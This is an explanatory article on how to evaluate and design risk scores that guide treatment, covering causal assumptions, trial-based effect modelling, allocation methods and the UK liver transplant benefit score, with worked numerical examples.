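Boeken and colleagues show that hospitals unable to randomise can't determine a score's effect from their existing records without further assumptions. Records from before the score was introduced contain no information about how staff will respond to it, and records from afterwards don't show what would have happened without it.

The missing half can be estimated if the hospital has measured what they call a domain pivot in both settings. This is a set of variables Z that accounts for the score's whole influence on the outcome. Among people with the same characteristics X and the same Z, outcomes must be the same on average with and without the score:

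E[Y | X, Z, score in use] = E[Y | X, Z, score not in use].

Treatment is the natural candidate for Z. Suppose that before a score is introduced, doctors treat 40% of a group of similar patients. Over five years, 10% of treated and 30% of untreated patients die, or 22% overall. In a short pilot, doctors who see the score treat 70% of such patients. The hospital can then predict, without waiting five years, a death rate of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%, and so a deployment effect of −6 percentage points.

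Boeken and colleagues do this with many characteristics by using repeated regression. The hospital first fits a model that predicts the outcome from X and Z in the setting where it knows the outcomes. It then uses the model to predict outcomes for people in the other setting and averages the predictions. Instead of retraining naively, the hospital can regress those predictions on X alone to get each patient's risk without the score.

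Hidden confounding would make the prediction of 16% wrong. For example, doctors may have treated the 40% who were fit enough to benefit, and the other 30% whom they treat because of the score may be frailer. Treated patients in the pilot would then die more often than treated patients in the old records. The prediction also fails if the score affects patients other than through the recorded treatment, such as by changing how closely nurses watch them. The old records must include both treated and untreated patients of each kind, so the method can't be used for the cancer centre that gave everyone radiotherapy.

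### What to record

All these designs depend on records that agencies often don't keep. For each person, an agency needs to record:

- the score, with its date, the version of the model, the cut-off in force and whether staff saw it;
- the treatment the person received and when, including for people below the cut-off;
- the outcome, measured the same way for everyone, whether or not the score flagged them;
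- the groups to which the person belongs, including the hospital, school or office as well as characteristics such as age, sex and race.

Gaps in any of these can weaken a study. At Stanford, the database mixed real alerts with test alerts that staff never saw, and it did not show which patients were receiving only comfort care when their score was calculated. Gallo and colleagues had to keep all these patients in the analysis, which probably made the effect look smaller. In Wisconsin, the record of help was missing, so the weak result could not be explained.

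An agency with good records can notice some problems before any outcomes are known. If a score leads doctors to withdraw a treatment from one group, the share of that group receiving it will fall within weeks. The fall doesn't prove harm, because the treatment may not have been helping. But if trials have shown that the treatment helps such patients, the hospital has enough reason to intervene without waiting for deaths.

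### What regulators and guidelines ask for

The main guidelines for research on prediction models cover how well a model predicts. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies that develop a model or test its performance. Wong and colleagues followed it in their 2026 study, which reports AUCs, calibration, false alarms and a fairness audit, but not the model's effect on patients. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether such studies are biased and whether they apply to the reviewers' own patients. Both tools are useful for assessing prediction studies, but a score can do well on both without anyone having tested whether using it helps patients.

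American regulators have also concentrated on products before they are in use. Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2020. Under guidance finalised in 2024, the FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance on a plan for future updates, including how they will test each one. Liley and colleagues' objection to the 2019 proposal still applies if those tests measure only predictive performance.

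The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, build in automatic logging and monitor performance after sale. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider will have to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers will also have to report serious incidents, including deaths that their systems cause. The European Medicines Agency's paper on AI, from the same year, covers the use of AI in developing and monitoring medicines, so it doesn't set rules for most hospital risk scores.

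Incident reports work best when one case is visibly wrong, such as a patient who gets ten times the right dose. When a cancer centre withholds radiotherapy because of a score and a patient with a fast-growing tumour dies within six months, the death looks like the expected course of the disease. Only a comparison with similar patients who got the treatment would reveal the harm, and the Act's monitoring duties don't specifically require this comparison.

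## What should a score predict if it is to guide treatment?

Developers can avoid much of this harm by choosing a prediction target that suits the treatment decision. Van Geloven and colleagues advise them to make this choice while planning the score, and to tell users which treatment its predictions assume.

### Matching the prediction to the decision

| The score predicts | What it can support | Data it needs |
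|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | Planning, or offering something new on top of usual care | Ordinary records |
| Untreated risk | Leaving out people with little to gain, or putting those in most danger first | Records of untreated people, with the reasons why doctors treat |
| Risk under each option | Choosing between treatments | A trial, or records of people who had each option, with the reasons |
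| Treatment effect | Sharing out a scarce treatment to prevent the most harm | The same, but usually for many more people |

Sometimes a patient's risk without treatment is enough to decide. If that risk is only 1%, a doctor can rule out a burdensome drug without knowing its exact effect. A poor prognosis with treatment is a weaker reason to withhold it, because a patient with a 10% chance of surviving on an ECMO machine may have no chance without it.

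Predicting a person's risk both with and without treatment is more informative than predicting only the difference. Treatment that lowers risk from 8% to 3% has the same benefit, 5 percentage points, as treatment that lowers it from 60% to 55%. But patients may feel differently about the two, and an agency that puts the worst-off first would treat the person whose risk is 60% without treatment.

Predictions of the outcome under a specified treatment option also stay valid for longer. If courts expand services that help defendants avoid rearrest, a score fitted to older records overstates defendants' risk. Liu and colleagues cite legal scholars who call these "zombie predictions". But defendants' risk without the services need not change when more people receive them, so a score that predicts that risk can remain accurate.

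### Prediction under intervention, step by step

A prediction under intervention estimates what would happen to a person under a stated treatment option. Van Geloven and colleagues list the choices a developer has to make, and a statin score can illustrate them.

The target population should include only people who face the treatment decision and could receive any of the options. A score for deciding whether to start a statin therefore excludes people who already take one or cannot tolerate them. The developer then defines the moment of decision, so that the score uses only what a doctor knows at that moment. Follow-up also starts then for everyone in the data, which prevents immortal time bias. Measuring the inputs before treatment keeps its effects, such as lowered cholesterol, out of the score.

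Developers should then define the outcome, the period it covers and the treatment options. "No statin today" is a different option from "no statin for ten years", because many people who decline today will start later.

The developer must also record the confounders, even if the score does not use them as inputs. Suppose 1,000 women have the same values for the score's inputs, but 400 have a history of hypertension, which is not an input. A drug halves every woman's risk, and doctors prescribe it more often to women with hypertension.

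| | Women on the drug | Heart attacks among them | Women not on the drug | Heart attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 300 | 45 | 100 | 30 |
| No hypertension | 100 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 400 | 50 (12.5%) | 600 | 80 (13.3%) |

The drug seems to lower risk by less than 1 point. To correct this estimate, the developer can weight the women not on the drug to represent all 1,000. Each of the 100 with hypertension counts four times, to represent 400, and each of the 500 without it counts 1.2 times, to represent 600. The untreated risk is then (30 × 4 + 50 × 1.2) / 1,000, or 18%. The same calculation for women on the drug gives 9%. The score can predict 18% without the drug and 9% with it for any woman with these inputs, even if she has never had her blood pressure taken.

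When a treatment option lasts for years, the developer has to reweight the data repeatedly. To estimate ten-year risk without a statin, the developer stops following people when they start one and gives more weight to similar people who have not. If 60 of 100 people with rising cholesterol start a statin in year three, each of the other 40 counts as 2.5 people from then on.

The developer also has to weight the women in the test data when checking the score. Of the 1,000 women, 130 had heart attacks, so an ordinary calibration check would compare the predicted 18% with an observed rate of 13% and make a correct score look wrong. But if nobody recorded an important confounder, even the weighted check will contain the same error as the score and will seem to confirm it.

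### What has to be true

The weighting works only under two main assumptions. Write X for the score's inputs, L for the other confounders and T for treatment. No unmeasured confounding means that, among people alike on X and L, the treated and the untreated would have had the same average outcomes under the same option:

E[Y(t) | X, L, T = 1] = E[Y(t) | X, L, T = 0], for t = 0 and t = 1.

This fails if doctors also prescribe the drug because of something they notice but don't write down. No test on the records can rule that out, although developers can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the result.

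Overlap means that people of every kind had some chance of each option:

0 < P(T = 1 | X, L) < 1.

If every woman with hypertension had taken the drug, the data could not be used to estimate their risk without it. The estimate is also unreliable when very few women are untreated. If only 4 of the 400 had not taken the drug, each would count as 100 women, and one extra heart attack among them would raise the estimated risk for the whole group by 10 percentage points.

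Liu and colleagues add that the recorded treatment must be the one the prediction refers to, and that treating one person must not affect another. Vaccines break the second condition because they also protect people who don't get them.

### Estimating effects from a trial

A randomised trial removes confounding by design, so ordinary prediction methods can estimate risk under each treatment option. But trials are often small and have strict entry rules. Participants may also drop out or stop their treatment, and Van Geloven and colleagues point out that estimating the effect of sustained treatment then requires causal methods.

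The PATH statement, guidance that David Kent and other researchers published in 2020, describes two ways to predict who benefits most in a trial. In risk modelling, researchers predict each participant's risk without treatment and see how the treatment effect varies with it, for example by comparing the effect across four equal groups ranked by risk. In effect modelling, they let the predicted effect vary directly with individual characteristics such as age or sex. The statement advises more caution with effect modelling, unless earlier evidence supports the differences in effect being modelled.

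Caution about effect modelling is sensible because it has to estimate many small differences at once. Rekkas and colleagues cite simulations in which it often predicted the wrong size of benefit, though it ranked patients better than risk modelling when their characteristics did change the effect. By contrast, researchers who applied risk modelling to the data from 32 large trials found that high-risk and low-risk patients gained substantially different amounts.

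A hybrid treats the effect as a smooth function of untreated risk. If L now stands for the log odds of a person's untreated risk, the model is

log odds of the outcome = a + b·L + T·(c + d·L).

When d is zero, the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Otherwise, its relative effect changes with risk. Only c and d describe the treatment's effect, however many characteristics went into L.

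Rekkas and colleagues compared versions of this model in 648 simulated settings. The table gives the typical error in predicted benefit, in percentage points, for trials with 4,250 patients.

| How the relative effect really varies with risk | Model with a constant odds ratio | Model with a linear change | Model with a flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| In a straight line | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
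| Along a strong curve | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The linear version performs only slightly worse than the simpler model when that model is right, and much better when it is wrong. With 17,000 patients, the flexible curve did better on the curved pattern. Using a statistical criterion to select a model was less reliable. In two settings, this led to the constant odds ratio in about a quarter of runs, although that model was wrong. Most simulations assumed that benefit depends on risk, which favours these models, but the conclusions also held in a few that did not.

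Rekkas and colleagues note that estimating untreated risk with a model fitted only to a trial's untreated patients biases the predicted benefits of treatment. The model partly fits chance variation in those patients' outcomes, so untreated patients with high scores did worse than treated patients with equally high scores would have done without treatment. The treatment then seems to help high-risk people more than it does. Researchers can reduce this bias by fitting the model to all the trial's patients, with treatment as an input, and then setting that input to zero to predict untreated risk.

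Even a good model may be poor at ranking people by how much they would benefit from treatment. In the GUSTO-I heart attack trial, models scored 0.525 on a version of the AUC that measures this ranking, where 0.5 is chance.

Causal forests, a method that Stefan Wager and Susan Athey published in 2018, automate effect modelling. A forest combines many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Each tree repeatedly splits people by their characteristics, using the split that makes the estimated effects on its two sides differ most. The method uses half of a tree's data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so a split that exploits chance doesn't also exaggerate the effect. The forest estimates the effect for a new person by averaging over people who tend to land in the same branches. In the New York experiment with student reminders, a causal forest did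 somewhat worse than the rule that assumed a constant odds ratio.

Sometimes an agency wants only the average effect among high-risk people, but its trial has few of them. *Estimating Group Average Treatment Effects in High-Risk Populations with Unobserved Target Membership* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses everyone in the data to model how the effect varies with W, a person's estimated chance of belonging to the high-risk group, then averages the effects, weighting each person by W. If half the participants have a W of 0.8 and a benefit of 6 points, and the others have a W of 0.2 and a benefit of 2 points, the estimate for the high-risk group is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 points. In simulations, this method was more precise than using only the high-risk people, with similar bias. The method assumes that, among people with the same W, those who are high-risk respond to treatment like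 those who are not, and its bias grew in simulations that strongly violated this assumption.

### Why the largest estimated effects disappoint

Suppose a treatment lowers risk by exactly 5 points in each of ten groups, and a trial estimates each group's benefit with a standard error of 3 points. By chance, the highest of the ten estimates will average 9.6 points. An agency that treats only that group will expect nearly twice the benefit it gets, and will think its targeting worked even though all ten groups benefit equally.

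When groups truly differ in how much they benefit, the problem is smaller but remains. A trial's estimate is an imperfect measure of a group's true benefit, so the earlier formula for proxy targets applies, with the true benefit as the goal and the trial's error as the discrepancy. If the average benefit is 5 points, and true benefits and errors both have a standard deviation of 3, the half of the groups with the highest estimates appear to gain 8.4 points on average but actually gain 6.7. Targeting them adds 1.7 points to the average benefit, half of the 3.4 it appears to add.

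The formula can also be used to correct the estimates, which can change their order if some are less precise than others. For example, a small group might have an estimated benefit of 9 points with a standard error of 6, and a large group an estimated benefit of 8 points with a standard error of 1. After correction, the small group's expected benefit is 5.8 points and the large group's is 7.7. An agency that uses the raw estimates will tend to choose small groups whose trial results were high by chance.

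Researchers can measure what targeting adds by choosing the groups using one part of a trial and estimating the benefit in the other. They can also swap the parts and repeat the process, so that every participant's data contribute to the estimate.

### When plain risk is enough

Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, ask when an outcome forecast is the best thing to know before acting. Their main example is a college that wants first-year students to return for a second year. Suppose students return only if they know enough calculus and don't have to work too many hours. Of 1,600 students, 300 have only the calculus problem, 300 have only the work problem, 100 have both and 900 have neither. The college can offer each student either tutoring or financial aid.

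A perfect forecast flags the 700 students who will leave, but it doesn't show what each one needs. If the college tutors all 700, 300 stay. A calculus test is worse at predicting who will leave, but it identifies the 400 who lack calculus. Tutoring only those 400 keeps the same 300 students for little more than half the cost.

Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, in models like this one, the forecast is the best single measurement only if one action would secure a good outcome for everybody. If tutoring alone would keep all 700 students, for example, the forecast would identify exactly the students whom tutoring helps. They also show that when several measurements can be used, the best set rarely includes a forecast.

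The proof compares the forecast with any imaginable measurement, including ones nobody has invented. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, a test that identified in advance which ones it would prevent would beat any risk score. No such test exists, so ranking patients by risk is still the best available choice if the drug reduces everyone's risk by the same fraction. The result also assumes that the planner knows exactly how each action works.

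In practice, the condition that one action helps everyone can be nearly true. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them money. If a large payment almost always prevents homelessness, a person's benefit from it is close to their risk of becoming homeless without it, so the agency only needs to predict that risk.

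Predicting plain risk is also enough when the treatment's effect barely varies between people. Suppose a treatment lowers risk by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. If half the people can be treated, perfectly selecting those who benefit most adds only 0.4 points to the average reduction among those treated. The agency can therefore give priority to the people at highest risk and lose little of the total benefit. But it first needs evidence that effects vary this little, which an average effect near zero does not provide.

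### Rough estimates can be good enough

An agency may need less data to choose whom to treat than to measure everyone's benefit. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, consider an agency that can treat only some of M groups, such as schools or age brackets. Estimating the treatment's effect on every group to within ε takes about M / ε² observations. Choosing groups that achieve a share 1 − ε of the greatest possible benefit typically takes only about M / ε. With 50 groups and a goal of 95%, that is about 1,000 observations instead of 20,000, ignoring constant factors.

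Even poor estimates can usually show which side of the cut-off a group is on if the group is far from it. Mistakes are more likely near the cut-off, but groups there benefit by similar amounts, so treating one instead of another loses little benefit. The estimates therefore need to be accurate only to within about √ε, which is 0.22 in this example. In data from five randomised trials, Casacuberta and Hardt found nearly optimal choices with even fewer observations than their formula suggests.

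The result requires that not too many groups have similar treatment effects, which is demanding. Effects are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a treatment lowers risk by between 0 and 10 percentage points, depending on the group, all the groups fall within a tenth of that scale, and estimates that can be off by 22 points are useless for telling them apart. Casacuberta and Hardt provide a check that an agency can run on its rough estimates to see whether its choice of groups is nearly optimal. They also find that treating slightly more or fewer groups can help when too many have effects near the cut-off.

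The experiments treat the effects estimated from each full trial as the truth and then measure how well smaller samples recover the best choice. Some of the differences between groups in the full trial are due to chance, so the experiments may overstate how much the chosen groups would really benefit. The theory also assumes that treatment harms no group on average.

Better targeting may not be the best use of money. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for comparing it with other improvements, such as adding places or making the treatment better. Suppose a programme lowers risk by 5 points per person when it treats half the applicants at random, and by 7.4 points when it ranks them perfectly. Random selection with 50% more places would prevent slightly more harm than perfect ranking with the original number. In one simple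 model the paper discusses, adding places is worth far more than better prediction when a programme is small. Its case studies of German job seekers and Ethiopian cash transfers show that the best improvement depends on the programme.

### Learning about effects while treating those in need

Agencies often avoid trials because they don't want to refuse help to people at high risk. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise in which everyone has some chance of treatment, but people with greater need have a higher one. If p(X) is the chance of treatment for someone with characteristics X, and outcomes vary equally with and without treatment, the part of the uncertainty that the agency can control is proportional to the average of

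1 / p(X) + 1 / (1 − p(X)).

This quantity is smallest, at 4, when everyone has a 50% chance of treatment, as in an ordinary trial. It becomes infinite if anyone is certain to be treated or certain not to be, which the overlap assumption rules out. Wilder and Welle's method finds the treatment probabilities that minimise this quantity while directing a required amount of help to people in need.

Suppose half the applicants have an untreated risk of 40%, the other half have 20%, and the agency has places for half of all applicants. It gives each higher-risk applicant an 80% chance of a place and each lower-risk applicant a 20% chance. The average untreated risk of those treated is then 36%, which is 90% of what strict targeting would achieve. The formula gives 6.25, compared with 4 for an ordinary trial, so the agency needs about 1.6 times as many people to measure the average effect equally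 well.

Wilder and Welle found similar trade-offs in records from Allegheny County's human services department, where Welle works. Their designs often kept 90% of the value of strict targeting while needing a sample less than twice as large as a trial's. An agency can apply the method to any existing score and can require fair treatment of particular groups. But in the example, one in five people at high risk still goes without help, and the agency learns mainly about the average effect. Wilder and Welle argue that the average effect is often more useful to know, because it shows which programmes deserve expansion.

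### A benefit score for liver transplants

A score that predicts benefit can fail too. In March 2018, the UK introduced a national scheme that uses such a score to offer livers from donors who have died of brain death. According to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

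estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

The UK score for allocating donor livers uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, 2023). The compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

By the standards above, this looks like a good design because it predicts survival under both options, for a defined group of patients, when the decision is made. But researchers cannot randomly refuse people a transplant, so both predictions rest on records of patients whom doctors selected. The patients also compete for the same livers, so treating one of them affects the others.

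The five-year limit is a more basic problem. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 62-year-old would live for 2.5 years without and 4.4 with. Over five years, the younger patient gains 1.3 years and the older one 1.9, so the score ranks the older patient first. Suppose also that neither would live past five years without a transplant, but that with one the younger patient could expect another 30 years after that and the older one another 12. Their full gains are then about 31 and 14 years. The score measures benefit over five years, which is only a proxy for the lifetime benefit that matters.

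PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, makes this criticism and explains that the scheme's designers lacked longer-term data. It also quotes a 2024 study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, which found that the score favours older patients. Some older patients whose disease is too mild to qualify for the waiting list would have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

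The charities accept that fewer people die while waiting under the scheme, and that death rates have become similar across ages as livers have moved from younger to older patients, whose needs the previous system met less well. Counting every future year of life instead would strongly favour the young and require forecasts decades ahead. Choosing how many future years to count is therefore partly a moral decision, which the designers made when they fixed the formula.

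The charities also object that the score leaves out quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Someone like this can have a low risk of dying soon, and therefore a low score, but still have a great deal to gain from a transplant.

The charities, citing Attia, Rowe and colleagues, say that the scheme's monitoring committee found a separate, unintended consequence for patients with liver cancer and that NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the algorithm. In April 2025, the charities were still asking whether the change had worked. If doctors remove patients from the waiting list because their tumours have grown too large for a transplant, those patients' later deaths don't count as deaths on the list, so waiting-list records can make cancer look safer than it is.

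NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In 2025, it formally reviewed whether the scheme should continue in its current form, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report in September 2025, describes the main recommendations, which include no longer using age as an unadjusted variable and basing priority on need, with measures of quality of life as well as the risk of death. The review also recommended a simpler formula, a tool for calculating scores, and an appeals process.

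Choosing an outcome would still be difficult if scores were based on need instead of benefit. The review found that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients, but a score based only on the risk of death while waiting would again put people with years of severe symptoms near the back of the queue.

NHS Blood and Transplant announced in its bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, names Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 criticism, and Lisa Mumford as leaders of the work to implement it. The organisation still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the way it matches livers to patients. PSC Support wants hospitals to keep control of livers from donors who died of circulatory failure until the new system has proved fair, because doctors have used those livers to help patients whom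 the score disadvantages. It also points out that some changes to the scheme that officials had agreed were still not in place after more than five years.
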